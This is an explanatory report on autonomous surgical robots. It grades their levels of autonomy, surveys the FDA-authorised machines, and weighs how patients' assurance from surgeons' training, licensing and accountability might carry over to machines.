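# Surgeons' credentials and autonomous surgical robots: how patients are assured, and what could assure them about a machine

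## Surgical robots that act on their own and how their autonomy is graded

A surgical robot is a machine whose computer-controlled parts hold, aim or move an instrument that enters a patient's body. Hospitals have used such machines since the early 1990s, and in nearly all of them a surgeon commands every movement. A smaller group, called autonomous surgical systems, plan or carry out part of an operation without a person steering each movement. A licensed surgeon, called the supervising surgeon, watches the machine and is responsible for stepping in when something goes wrong.

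Before a surgeon operates alone, teachers have watched them work for years, a state has licensed them, and a hospital has approved them for particular procedures. Few patients check any of this, but it is a large part of why they accept surgery from a stranger. Nobody has settled what would give patients the same assurance about a machine. The urgency of that question depends on how much surgical robots already do alone, and published accounts differ on this more than they should.

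### Teleoperation and autonomy

The best-known surgical robot is the da Vinci, made by the US company Intuitive Surgical. It works by teleoperation: the surgeon sits at a console, watches a camera picture and moves hand controls, and the robot's arms copy those movements with instruments inside the patient. Software may filter out a tremor or scale down a large hand movement, but the arms don't start any movement themselves. *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns* (Jacobs, 2026) cites company figures that more than 60,000 surgeons have used the da Vinci in over 12 million procedures. People who say they have had "robotic surgery" almost always mean this kind of surgery.

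The TSolution One, a bone-cutting robot from Think Surgical, instead follows a plan that its software draws up for each patient's hip or knee. The robot mills the bone while the surgeon watches the monitor and the cutter. Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, use these two machines to mark the ends of the range of autonomy in current practice.

Operating a surgical robot from farther away does not make it more autonomous. The da Vinci's console normally stands a few steps from the patient, but Jacobs mentions a surgeon in London who used a robot to operate on the prostate of a patient in Gibraltar, more than 1,000 miles away. According to Medmarc's *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a medical device may go on sale, calls this kind of surgery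 remote teleoperation in a September 2026 draft guidance. The guidance does not cover autonomous robots.

News reports regularly blur the line between teleoperation and autonomy. In July 2026 two humanoid robots at the University of California San Diego removed gallbladders from live pigs. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) explained just below its headline that surgeons had controlled the robots' movements remotely. *World First* (Cockerill, 2026) also described robots that surgeons operated. The surgeries were an unusual feat of teleoperation and provide no evidence about autonomy.

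### Levels 0 to 5

In *Medical robotics*, Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) set out the six levels usually used to grade a surgical robot. They saw that self-driving cars had defined levels of automation and surgical robots had none. The levels are easier to follow with four functions that Nagy and Haidegger (2022), in *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, take from an international technical report on medical equipment: generating options, selecting one, executing it and monitoring the result. At higher levels, the machine takes over more of these functions from the surgeon.

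- Level 0, no autonomy: the surgeon does everything, as in an appendix removal with hand-held instruments.
- Level 1, robot assistance: the surgeon has continuous control and the robot guides or restrains the hand. One example is an arm that lets the surgeon move a bone cutter freely inside a planned boundary and resists at the edge.
- Level 2, task autonomy: the surgeon starts a defined task and the robot performs it. Yang and colleagues give the example of stitching. The surgeon indicates where a running suture should go, the robot sews it, and the surgeon watches and intervenes if necessary.
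- Level 3, conditional autonomy: the robot also works out how to do the task, and a human chooses among its strategies or approves the one on offer. The TSolution One, which designs the bone cuts and makes them once the surgeon agrees, is the standard case.
- Level 4, high autonomy: the robot makes medical decisions while a qualified doctor supervises. Yang and colleagues compare it to a resident, a surgeon in training, who performs the operation under a senior colleague's eye. A robot at this level might remove a gallbladder, deciding for itself where to clip and cut and changing its plan when it meets an artery in an odd place.
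- Level 5, full autonomy: the operation needs no human. In its broad form this would be a robot able to do every procedure that a general surgeon does, and in 2017 Yang and colleagues called it science fiction.

Writers apply the scale differently. Yang and colleagues put teleoperated robots at level 0, because the robot only makes the motions the surgeon wants. Lee and colleagues keep level 0 for surgery without any robot and place the da Vinci at level 1. The January 2026 review *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery* can therefore class most commercial systems as level 0, while Lee and colleagues class most as level 1, without any disagreement about what the machines do.

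The border between levels 3 and 4 is harder to draw. Under the 2017 definitions, a robot that works out a single plan, recommends it and waits for the surgeon's approval is level 3. Lee and colleagues, however, describe a level 4 robot as one that selects the best plan itself and proceeds once the surgeon approves, provided it can also adjust the plan during the procedure and finish without the surgeon stepping in. Two careful readers could therefore grade the same machine differently, especially if they had only the maker's brochure to go on.

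A robot's grade is also a poor guide to its risk. Lee and colleagues grade each robot by its most autonomous feature, however minor, and they note that risk depends on the procedure. A level 3 robot that harvests hair can do less damage than a level 1 robot working beside the aorta. The FDA classifies devices by risk and does not use these levels. Agler (2026), an official at the agency's device centre, drew autonomy as a continuous band from full human control to full autonomy in the talk *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices*.

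### What is on the market

Lee and colleagues made the most thorough count of authorised machines. They screened 37,981 records from FDA databases, covering decisions from January 2015 to December 2023, and merged successive versions of the same robot. That left 49 surgical robots: 42 at level 1 (86%), four at level 2 (8%) and three at level 3 (6%). None was at level 4 or 5. One researcher did the screening and relied partly on manufacturers' websites, so a borderline machine could well belong a level up or down, but it would take many such errors to change the overall distribution. The count leaves out robots that deliver radiation or focused ultrasound, since those need no incision.

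These are the seven machines above level 1, with the year the FDA first authorised each one or an earlier version of it.

| Machine and maker | Level | Used for | What the machine does itself | First authorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senhance (Asensus Surgical) | 2 | Keyhole surgery of the abdomen and pelvis | Moves the camera | 2017 |
| CorPath GRX (Corindus, Siemens Healthineers) | 2 | Catheter procedures in the heart and blood vessels | Makes set movements that help to steer the devices | 2012 |
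| AquaBeam (Procept BioRobotics) | 2 | Enlarged prostate | Removes tissue with a water jet, following the surgeon's map | 2017 |
| TMINI (Think Surgical) | 2 | Knee replacement | Corrects for movements of the surgeon's hand | 2023 |
| TSolution One (Think Surgical) | 3 | Hip and knee replacement | Plans the cuts and mills the bone | 2015 |
| iSR'obot Mona Lisa 2.0 (Biobot) | 3 | Prostate biopsy | Proposes where to sample and positions the needle guide | 2011 |
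| ARTAS iX (Venus Concept) | 3 | Hair transplants | Tracks hair follicles, aligns itself and harvests them | 2011 |

The level 2 robots have little in common. Senhance controls the camera, which is a convenience for the surgeon, who still handles the instruments. AquaBeam cuts away prostate tissue, which is surgery in the ordinary sense. Judging how much of an operation a robot performs therefore requires knowing what it does, not just its level.

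Yang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that some devices had already reached level 3, and the 2024 count found no new level 3 robots after 2015. Their autonomy owes little to recent AI. It is mostly closed-loop control, in which the machine measures its position, compares it with the plan and corrects itself by fixed rules. Lee and colleagues found machine learning in the FDA documents of only two of the 49 robots, for tasks such as moving the camera and matching the patient's position to a scan. Venus Concept advertises machine learning in the ARTAS iX, but the FDA's summary documents do not mention it.

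By December 2026 the total had grown to more than 50 FDA-authorised robotic systems, according to *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*. This is a report by RAPS, a society of regulatory specialists, on a workshop that the agency held that month on autonomous and remotely operated robots. The FDA may define a robotic system more broadly or more narrowly than Lee and colleagues did, so the gap between the two totals is a poor measure of how many robots are new. Alexander (2025), in *CMR, Medtronic secure FDA nod for robotic surgical systems*, reported the clearance of two of the additions, Medtronic's Hugo and CMR Surgical's Versius Plus, both teleoperated. (Clearance is the US route to market for a device that its maker has shown to be substantially equivalent to one already on sale.) Agler's examples include software for Moon Surgical's Maestro robot that recognises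 an instrument in the picture and moves the camera to keep it centred.

The most important addition here is a knee-replacement robot from Monogram Technologies, which plans from a CT scan. Its maker calls it semi-autonomous, which would probably put it at level 2 or 3. The FDA cleared it in March 2025. Zimmer Biomet (2025), the implant company that bought Monogram that October, expected to sell it by early 2027. None of these additions reaches level 4. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, a systematic review of August 2026, identifies no level 4 or 5 device in clinical use.

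### Whether any robot has reached level 4

Jacobs, a professor of surgery, disagrees. He wrote in a publication of the American College of Surgeons in June 2026 that robot-assisted surgery "has reached Level 4" and that only level 5 remains experimental. His evidence is that AI-trained robots have removed gallbladders without direct human intervention. They did so in a 2025 laboratory experiment, SRT-H, at Johns Hopkins University. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* that all eight gallbladders were outside a living body. Jacobs has a fair case if he means what a robot can do in a laboratory. But he names no level 4 product that a hospital could buy, and the FDA's records up to the end of 2023 contained none.

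Part of the dispute is only about how to label machines that surgeons have used for years. *Surgery 4.0*, an article of August 2026, also reports level 4 in everyday practice, giving laser eye surgery and robotic bone milling as examples. In the eye operation, the surgeon sets the parameters and docks the eye to the machine, and the lasers then cut a flap and reshape the cornea in a programmed sequence. The laser makes no medical decision, so it would be level 2 under the 2017 definitions. Lee and colleagues grade bone-milling robots of this kind at level 3.

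*Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*, a review of January 2026, errs in the opposite direction when it states that there have been no clinical investigations of autonomous surgical AI on human patients. That may be true of chest surgery, but it is too strong a claim for bone surgery. In July 2025 MedTech Dive reported Monogram's announcement that its robot had completed the first fully autonomous saw-based knee replacement on a patient, at a hospital in Ahmedabad, India. The operation was part of a trial of 102 knee replacements with three months of follow-up. "Fully autonomous" is the company's phrase and should not be taken to mean level 5, since Zimmer Biomet describes the same technology as surgeon-guided. In November 2026 Zimmer Biomet (2026) announced "Surgeon-Guided Autonomy" as a separate technology category, a name that matches no level on the scale.

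*AI-driven perioperative risk stratification and complication management in craniomaxillofacial surgery*, a July 2026 review, describes a dental robot that Guo and colleagues used to restore teeth after reconstruction of the upper jaw. The robot chose the position, angle and depth of each implant from a scan. It then drilled the sites and placed the implants, using an infrared camera to follow small movements of the patient's head.

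These examples involve bone because bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, so the plan stays accurate once the robot has located the bone. Soft tissue stretches, slides and bleeds, which makes the plan less accurate as the cutting proceeds. Some robots do already act on the soft tissue of living patients. AquaBeam removes prostate tissue, and the ARTAS iX takes hair follicles from the scalp. Each does one narrow job within limits that a surgeon has set.

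The reviews published during 2026 identify no robot that has autonomously performed a whole soft-tissue operation on a living person. *From the operating room to the cloud*, from October, describes the evidence as predominantly preclinical even for autonomous parts of operations. Its leading example is the STAR robot, which stitched the intestines of pigs. Nordqvist reports the same judgement from a May review in *Nature Reviews Urology*, which found the more advanced demonstrations only in animals and in tissue outside the body. As of early December 2026, the authorised products go no higher than level 3, at least one company is testing a more autonomous machine on patients' bones, and level 4 surgery on soft tissue has been achieved only in the laboratory.

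### Public money for the next step

The US government is paying for research meant to go well beyond this. In August 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health, or ARPA-H, named seven teams that will share up to $175.3 million over five years in a programme called Autonomous Interventions and Robotics. Its main target is stroke, which can be treated by thrombectomy, a procedure in which a specialist threads a device through the blood vessels to the brain and pulls out the clot. Only about 12% of the patients who need a thrombectomy receive one, and half of Americans live more than an hour from an advanced care centre. A robot that could do the procedure without a specialist at hand would let more patients receive it.

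Siemens Healthineers, Philips, the company Magnendo and the University of California San Diego are each building a robot to travel through blood vessels. The software company Kitware will provide a simulated testbed for all four. Teams at Stanford and Berkeley are developing microbots, which are small enough to move through the body by themselves, to remove clots, take tissue samples and relieve pressure in the brain.

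The stated aim is for robots to perform entire interventions without direct human input, which would be level 4 or 5. A team could meet all the milestones by 2031 without treating a patient. After 24 months it must show autonomous capabilities in a benchtop or biological model, and after 60 months it must show fully autonomous interventions in realistic models, animals or human cadavers.

A surgeon's training, licence and hospital record give patients reason to trust the surgeon's work, but no equivalent record yet covers the part of an operation that a robot carries out alone. As that part grows, patients can rely on the surgeon's credentials for less of the operation.

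## The argument from professional accountability and what patients rely on

Some surgeons think patients will have much less reason to expect competent care once robots do part of the operating alone. Jacobs, the professor of surgery who places current robots at level 4, defends a version of this view in his June 2026 article for the American College of Surgeons, though the opinions are his own. Surgeons have traditionally examined the patient, explained the operation, performed it and answered for the result. Jacobs thinks this continuity fosters trust and accountability. He asks whether the surgeon, the hospital, the manufacturer or the programmer is accountable if a machine does the operating and something goes wrong.

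Jacobs doesn't lay his argument out in steps. A fuller version might go like this:

1. A surgeon has demonstrated competence to people qualified to judge it.
2. Outside bodies can restrict what a surgeon does, or stop the surgeon from operating.
3. A surgeon who harms a patient owes an explanation and may suffer consequences, and so has a reason to take care.
4. Patients can know all this about a surgeon they have never met.
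5. An autonomous surgical system offers none of these things.
6. Patients therefore lack the assurance about an autonomous system that they have about a surgeon.

The conclusion depends on the unstated assumption that nothing else could provide the same assurance, but a long record of good results might. Some of the argument's steps are also weaker than they look.

### How well the steps hold up

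Examiners see only a sample of a surgeon's work and infer from it how later patients will fare. Some evidence supports this inference, since surgical skill predicts outcomes. Qualified people can examine a robot too. A robot's test is in one respect more informative, because it applies to every copy with the same hardware and software, while a surgeon's examination applies only to that surgeon. But a single software update can make the robot's test result out of date.

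Outside bodies also have power over machines, since a regulator can act against an unsafe product and a hospital can stop using it. This may even be easier than suspending a surgeon, because switching off a robot doesn't end anyone's career.

The main difference between a surgeon and a robot is the incentive to take care. A robot can't fear a lawsuit or feel ashamed of a bad result, though it has less need of such motives because it doesn't get tired or hurry to finish before the weekend. The people who design, sell and buy the robot do need them, but they make most of their decisions long before the operation, whereas a surgeon's motives also affect decisions during it. Surgeons' motives don't all favour the patient, either. Jacobs cites a 2026 study that found an association between industry payments to surgeons and greater use of surgical robots.

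Patients also know less than the argument assumes. When Jacobs needed major surgery, he chose a surgeon who had successfully performed the same operation many times. Few patients would know how to find that out. Most have only a general belief that somebody checks surgeons, and that belief justifies confidence only if the checks work.

### Skill, care and redress

A good surgeon at a good hospital offers evidence of skill, an incentive to take care, and redress after harm. These three parts of accountability usually come together, but a patient can have one without another. A newly qualified surgeon has a strong incentive to be careful but only a short record of skill. A highly skilled surgeon without insurance may have little money to compensate an injured patient. A compensation fund could pay injured patients promptly without giving them any reason to expect a good operation.

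Before an operation, a patient mainly wants to know whether it will go well. Redress matters afterwards, to the minority who are harmed. It can pay for nursing and lost wages, but it can't undo a serious injury. Redress makes the risk easier to accept, but it is not in itself a reason to expect competent care. It makes harm less likely only if the prospect of paying makes somebody more careful.

With an autonomous system, trials could supply the evidence of skill, commercial and legal pressure could make the manufacturer careful, and an insurer could compensate patients for injuries. A patient might easily get one of these without the others, so it isn't enough to ask whether a robot is "accountable".

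### Trusting a surgeon and relying on a machine

Some philosophers think a machine lacks something that no test result could supply. Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust* distinguishes trusting people from merely relying on them. To trust people is to depend on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, let alone betrayed them.

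Baier also observed that when people entrust something to someone, they usually leave that person some discretion over how to look after it. A surgeon who finds an unexpected growth, for example, has to decide what to do about it because the anaesthetised patient can't be consulted. A level 4 robot, unlike a teleoperated one, would also have a good deal of discretion, but it would have no good will to guide its decisions.

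*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies this distinction to medicine. A burglar may rely on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday, but he doesn't trust her as a patient trusts the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. Hatherley argues that patients can rely on AI but can't trust it, because it has no motives and so can't wish them well. It would also make no sense to blame AI for a fatal mistake. People would instead hold the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital responsible.

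Hatherley is probably right about the machine, but the argument concerns trust between individuals and deliberately leaves out trust in institutions, so it weakens the case for autonomous surgery less than it might seem. A patient who needs an emergency operation may meet the surgeon only minutes beforehand, and is mostly trusting a hospital and a profession. Patients could still trust both if a robot operated.

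Mainz (2023), in *Medical AI*, replies more bluntly, "so what?" Mainz thinks patients care mostly about whether a system is reliable, and compares the complaint that AI can't be trustworthy to criticising a vintage sports car for not loving its owner back. Mainz also denies that a patient's trust creates a doctor's obligations. This seems right for surgery, since a surgeon owes proper care to an unconscious accident victim who has had no chance to trust anyone.

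The philosopher Onora O'Neill offers more helpful advice to a patient who has to make a decision, although *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) discusses companies rather than hospitals. She argues that the aim should be well-placed trust rather than more trust. The investors cheated by Bernie Madoff, for example, would not have benefited from trusting him more. O'Neill recommends judging honesty, competence and reliability in the specific matter at hand. Engineers and doctors can test a robot's competence and reliability, but the honesty to judge is that of the people who make claims about it. The loose use of "fully autonomous" is one reason to check.

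In the talk *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill describes systems of accountability as attempts to make it easier to judge whether professionals and institutions are trustworthy. On this view, a surgeon's licence is evidence that the surgeon is trustworthy, and patients might do without it if they had better evidence.

### Whether good results could replace credentials

The philosopher Alex John London thinks it matters more to patients that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why, and he applies this to medical software that can't explain its decisions. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) summarises his case before criticising it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Less accurate models put patients at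 risk, so on his view a blanket preference for simpler ones is "simply a lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit makes up for the errors.

London argued for putting accuracy ahead of explanations, and the same reasoning extends easily to credentials. A licence is a sign that a surgeon is probably good enough, but patients can see from a complication rate what happened to earlier patients. Jacobs relied on a surgeon's record when he was the patient. If a robot had removed 20,000 gallbladders and injured fewer people than surgeons did in comparable cases, it would be odd to refuse it because it had never taken a surgeon's oral examination.

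A surgeon can explain an accident afterwards, which seems to be an advantage, but even a sincere explanation may be mistaken. Hatherley and colleagues quote other researchers who point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and make up reasons after the event. The patient can still question the surgeon.

Hatherley and colleagues object that an accurate system doesn't necessarily make patients healthier, because their health also depends on how clinicians respond to its output. This is a strong objection to judging diagnostic software by its accuracy alone. It has less force for surgical robots if researchers count deaths and complications rather than, say, measure how evenly a robot spaces its stitches.

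A more serious problem is that, as Jacobs puts it, "not all cases are routine". Suppose a robot has operated on 1,000 patients without once cutting a particular artery. When an accident has never happened in *n* operations, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its true rate is about 3/*n*, so the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 operations without the accident, and even then the result would hold only if later patients resembled the earlier ones and the software stayed the same.

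Hardly any surgeon performs 30,000 operations of one kind, so a surgeon's own record is no better as evidence about rare disasters. Patients rely instead on the surgeon's ability to handle an unfamiliar situation. It is reasonable to expect someone to do this fairly well if they have studied the whole body, have seen many kinds of operation, and can stop and call a colleague. Nobody yet has similar grounds for expecting this of a surgical robot, which may fail in ways that a person would not. A robot that misreads a rare piece of anatomy could also harm more patients than a surgeon who does so, because every copy of the robot might make the same mistake until somebody noticed.

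Good results could therefore replace much of what credentials do in common operations on typical patients, but they are a poor substitute when the patient or situation is unusual.

### A safer robot for which nobody answers

Suppose a hospital offers the same operation by a licensed surgeon or by a robot. The surgeon causes serious complications in 40 of every 1,000 patients. The robot causes similar complications in 20, but its maker has gone bankrupt, the hospital has disclaimed responsibility, and nobody will explain any harm or pay for it.

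If those figures are right, most patients should choose the robot. Let *c* be the average share of an injury that redress compensates for, counting injured patients who receive nothing. Patients who choose the surgeon face an expected loss of 4% × (1 − *c*) of a serious injury, and patients who choose the robot face 2%. The surgeon is the better choice only if *c* is greater than one half. Redress might compensate for more than half of an injury that costs a patient a few weeks' wages, but it could hardly do so for death or permanent disability.

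The average may mislead some patients, however. If the robot's 20 victims mostly had unusual anatomy, other people with unusual anatomy might be safer with the surgeon.

A patient who hears that a robot has a 2% complication rate should also want to know who counted the complications, and what consequences that person would face for getting the count wrong. Jacobs notes that AI systems track every movement of a surgical robot but don't capture complications after the operation or long-term outcomes. Somebody has to follow patients after they go home, count their complications honestly and notice if an update makes the robot worse. People have little reason to do this work if nobody is held accountable for harm.

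In this example, accountability matters more for ensuring that evidence is reported honestly than for compensating the injured. The lack of accountability is also partly a choice, because a hospital can agree to investigate, publish its results and pay compensation even when no person can fairly be blamed for what a machine did. Philosophers call this absence of anyone to blame a responsibility gap.

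### What patients say about autonomous surgery

The newest study of patients' views comes from Vanderbilt University in Tennessee. Between April and July 2025, Wu, Varnado and colleagues interviewed 50 people who had recently had surgery (*Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, 2026). The interviewers described robots, still in development, that could carry out some actions without the surgeon's control, and asked patients how willing they would be to have surgery with one.

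On a five-point scale, 56% were "quite a bit" or "extremely" willing. The share was 43% (46% in the paper's abstract) if the robot would control the instruments, and 14% if it would control decisions that could leave the patient disabled. Many were happier with a robot operating on an appendix than on the brain.

All 50 expected the surgeon to be in the room. They wanted someone with medical knowledge to oversee the robot and step in if necessary, and some worried that surgeons who relied on robots would lose the ability to take over. One woman would ride in a self-driving car but didn't want a fully autonomous robot operating on her while she was under anaesthesia. A man who had been fifth or sixth on his surgeon's list that day saw the attraction of a machine that doesn't tire.

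The percentages are rough because only 9.7% of the people approached took part, and the interviewers first described several benefits of the robots, which may have made people more willing. Wu and colleagues also counted "somewhat willing" as low willingness, so not all of the other 44% refused.

*Robotic-assisted surgery in Egypt*, a 2025 survey of 539 patients, found that 20% would choose robotic surgery, 27% were unsure and 53% would not. Among the 30% who had heard of it before, 34% would choose it, compared with 14% of the rest. About 13% of patients thought that the robot performs the surgery while a surgeon stands by, so a few of those who refused may have been refusing autonomous surgery.

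Shen (2025), in *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, reports a larger survey, of 1,221 American adults, but it dates from October 2020. Respondents recruited online rated statements about three kinds of robot on a seven-point scale. They were least favourable to the autonomous robot, which the questionnaire defined as one that performs tasks "on its own, without direct interaction with the surgeon". The paper gives average attitudes, not the share of people who would accept an operation. Its "semiautonomous" robot only guides the surgeon and takes no independent action, so results for that category cannot be compared with those from Vanderbilt.

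Shen offers only weak evidence for the conclusion that views about safety, reliability and efficiency drive these attitudes. Answers to the questions on physical safety had a consistency score of 0.22, and answers to those on reliability scored 0.26. The paper treats anything below 0.5 as low. The strongest predictor in the statistical model was concern about lost time and inconvenience, which Shen plays down in the paper's summary.

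In *Robots for surgeons?*, Szabó, Őrsi and Csukonyi (2024) surveyed 197 health workers and potential patients in Hungary. Those with a positive attitude to surgical robots were more willing to have robotic surgery, which is unsurprising and doesn't explain the attitude.

Wu and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 727 members of the public, in which 72% believed that existing robotic surgery gave better outcomes, yet 55% preferred conventional surgery. At least 27% must therefore have preferred conventional surgery despite believing that robotic surgery gave better outcomes, so expected outcomes alone did not determine their preference.

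The surveys most clearly support human presence as something patients rely on, since every patient in the Vanderbilt study expected it. But presence may matter to patients largely because they think a surgeon in the room will prevent a bad outcome. The surveys contain almost no evidence about credentials. The Vanderbilt patients wanted to know about the surgical team's experience, which is closer to a track record than to a licence. No study had people choose between a robot with a stated complication rate and a surgeon with a worse one, so the surveys can't show whether patients care more about having a human surgeon or a lower complication rate.

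### Consent to an operation by a robot

Jacobs lists five things that patients must understand before surgery of this kind. Wu and colleagues gave their participants 18 topics and asked which they would need to know about to make an informed decision. The table matches Jacobs's list with the closest of those topics.

| What patients must understand, according to Jacobs | Closest topics in the Vanderbilt study, with the share of patients who needed them |
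|---|---|
| What procedure is being performed | None |
| Who, or what, is performing it | How the robot will be used (98%); its level of autonomy (74%) |
| Expected outcomes | Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work (78%) |
| Potential risks and complications | Unexpected complications (88%); risks of using the robot (82%) |
| Who is accountable if something goes wrong | None |

The omission in the last row is serious for anyone who wants to know how much accountability matters to patients. Patients could ask for the surgeon's plan if the robot failed, and 74% did, but no topic covered who would be accountable for an injury.

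Participants compared telling patients about the robot to telling them that a trainee will take part in the operation. They thought that in both cases patients should know who or what is operating and how experienced it is. They also wanted the option to refuse. Seventy percent wanted to know how many times the robot had performed the surgery, because they didn't want to be among its first patients.

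Some patients have to be among the first that an autonomous robot operates on. An honest surgeon would have to tell them that the expected outcomes are uncertain and perhaps that nobody has settled who would be liable. They could still agree, but disclosure would not establish who is accountable.

More disclosure doesn't always help, either. O'Neill warns that transparency only makes material public, and people with little time or knowledge often can't understand or assess it. A form covering all 18 topics could easily have this problem. A conversation about which steps the robot will perform, and what the surgeon will do if it fails, would probably help more.

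Many patients would leave much of the assessment to their surgeon. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study said they would be more inclined to accept the robot if their surgeon explained it thoroughly or recommended it. Such patients' consent would then depend on how well the surgeon can judge a robot, and a medical licence is not evidence of that ability.

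## How a surgeon is trained and judged ready to operate alone

General surgeons in the United States train for at least five years after medical school before they operate unsupervised. They log hundreds of operations and pass several tests, but examiners don't normally watch them operate on a patient. The surgeons who taught them judge whether they can operate safely on their own. How useful that judgement is to patients depends on how well it predicts the way later operations will go.

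### From medical school to certification

Two private bodies set most of the rules. The Accreditation Council for Graduate Medical Education (ACGME) accredits residencies, the hospital programmes in which new doctors train as specialists. The American Board of Surgery grants board certification to surgeons who have completed the training and passed the examinations. Certification is voluntary, unlike a licence, which is a state's legal permission to practise medicine.

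ACGME (2026) requires general surgery residents to complete 60 months of training, at least 54 of them in surgery. Under the American Board of Surgery's *Booklet of Information* (2025), residents must take part in at least 250 operations before their third year and perform at least 850 as surgeon by the end of residency. They must perform at least 200 of these as chief resident, the most senior trainee on the team. They must also guide junior colleagues through at least 25 operations.

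ACGME also sets minimums for particular kinds of surgery. The table compares the minimums in ACGME's *Defined Category Minimum Numbers for General Surgery Residents and Credit Role* (2019) with one programme's averages in Trinity Health Michigan's *2025 Defined Category Averages* (2025).

| Type of operation | Minimum per resident | Average for 2025 graduates at Trinity Health Michigan |
|---|---|---|
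| All major operations | 850 | 1,117 |
| Operations as chief resident | 200 | 303 |
| Gallbladder and bile ducts | 85 | 152 |
| Appendix | 40 | 85 |
| Complex keyhole surgery | 75 | 122 |
| Liver | 5 | 6 |
| Pancreas | 5 | 5 |

A resident can count an operation "as surgeon" without having done all of it. The American Board of Surgery's *General Surgery Training Requirements* allow credit for performing the critical parts under supervision, if the resident also helped with the diagnosis, the choice of operation and the care before and after. Residents log their own operations, and *Cardiovascular Surgery Procedural Training and Evaluation* cites a survey in which up to 12% of heart surgery residents admitted recording operations inaccurately to reach the required numbers.

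The board checks the overall totals when residents apply for its examinations, but Jalbert-Gerkens (2026), in *American Board of Surgery Update*, told residency administrators that the minimums for each category are not part of the application. ACGME enforces those minimums through its reviews of the programmes.

Applicants must also have passed two hands-on tests. Fundamentals of Laparoscopic Surgery tests keyhole technique on a training box with five tasks: moving pegs, cutting out a pattern, placing a tied loop, stitching with a knot tied outside the box, and stitching with a knot tied inside it. Fundamentals of Endoscopic Surgery tests how well applicants handle a flexible camera on a simulator.

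Candidates next take the written Qualifying Examination, which has about 300 multiple-choice questions and lasts eight hours. Those who pass and hold a full medical licence may take the oral Certifying Examination, which has three half-hour video sessions. In each, two experienced surgeons ask the candidate how to diagnose and treat common surgical problems. Candidates who apply straight after residency get four attempts at the written examination and three at the oral, and must pass both within seven years.

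These examinations hold some candidates back, at least for a while. Srivastava and Fox (2026) report in *Review Committee for Surgery Update* that the fifth percentile of programmes' first-time pass rates was 75% for the written examination and 62% for the oral. In the 5% of programmes with the lowest oral pass rates, more than a third of candidates failed at their first attempt.

The board may send someone to observe an applicant's clinical work, but it doesn't do so routinely. It warns that a certificate is "not meant to imply" competence in the full range of complex procedures, and leaves hospitals to decide which operations each surgeon may perform.

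British surgeons take longer to qualify. After medical school they usually spend two years as foundation doctors, two in core surgical training and about six in specialty training. They take one set of examinations before the specialty years and another near the end. Supervisors also assess individual operations, and a level 4 assessment means that the trainee can do the procedure unsupervised and deal with its complications. *Changing Autonomy in Operative Experience Through UK General Surgery Training* followed 311 trainees. It found that 3.2% had received a level 4 for gallbladder removal by the end of the first specialty year, 37.3% by the end of the third and 91.3% by the end of the sixth. The other 8.7% may have lacked the skill, or they may have had it without a recorded level 4 assessment.

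### How supervisors withdraw supervision

Entrustment is a supervisor's decision that a trainee may do a given task with less supervision. Surgeons have always made such decisions, mostly without writing them down. The American Board of Surgery concedes that the profession relied for years on "surrogate measures of competence" such as case logs and test results. In July 2023 the board introduced entrustment ratings at all accredited US general surgery residencies. The ratings cover 18 "entrustable professional activities", most of which involve common problems such as appendicitis, hernia or gallbladder disease.

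Surgeons usually remove a gallbladder through small cuts, guided by a camera. They have to cut the cystic duct, which drains the gallbladder, and the artery that supplies it. The main danger is cutting the common bile duct, which carries bile from the liver to the gut, after mistaking it for the cystic duct. Before cutting the duct or the artery, the surgeon therefore clears away fat and scar tissue until only two structures are visible running into the gallbladder. Surgeons call this the critical view of safety.

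A supervisor watches how the resident gets to that view, handles tissue and reacts to surprises, then rates the resident from 1 to 4. The descriptions below condense those in the American Board of Surgery's *Evaluation & Management of a Patient with Gallbladder Disease*.

| Rating | What the resident can do in the operation | What the supervisor does |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited participation | Describes the steps; finds the duct and artery with help | Shows and tells |
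| 2. Direct supervision | Stitches smoothly; places clips with guidance; sometimes strays from the right layer of tissue | Helps actively throughout |
| 3. Indirect supervision | Operates safely when the anatomy is straightforward; needs help to adapt when it isn't | Helps a little, at the table in harder cases or by checking in on routine ones |
| 4. Practice ready | Adapts to unexpected anatomy; changes the plan; calls for assistance when a complication occurs | Comes when asked |

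The rating is a forecast of how far the trainee can be trusted with the same problem in future, whereas an ordinary grade would describe only the operation that had just ended. The American Board of Surgery's *ABS GS EPA Speakers Bureau Grand Rounds* (2024) shows the version that the board piloted, in which supervisors completed a sentence beginning "If faced with this problem in the future, I trust this trainee".

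A committee of at least three teachers reviews all of a resident's evaluations at least twice a year and advises the programme director, who makes the final decision on promotion. No single rating is enough to end a resident's supervision. The supervising surgeon still decides how much of each operation to hand over, depending on both the patient and the resident.

The ACGME distinguishes three degrees of supervision. Under direct supervision, the supervisor is physically present for the key parts. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor is elsewhere but immediately available, and under oversight, the supervisor reviews the case afterwards. The board's rating of 3 is looser, since it allows for a supervisor at the operating table. New residents start under direct supervision and move beyond it one task at a time. A second-year resident might drain an abscess with the supervisor down the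 corridor but still need the supervisor at the table to remove a gallbladder. Before finishing, every resident must show that they can do common operations, including gallbladder removal, under indirect supervision or oversight.

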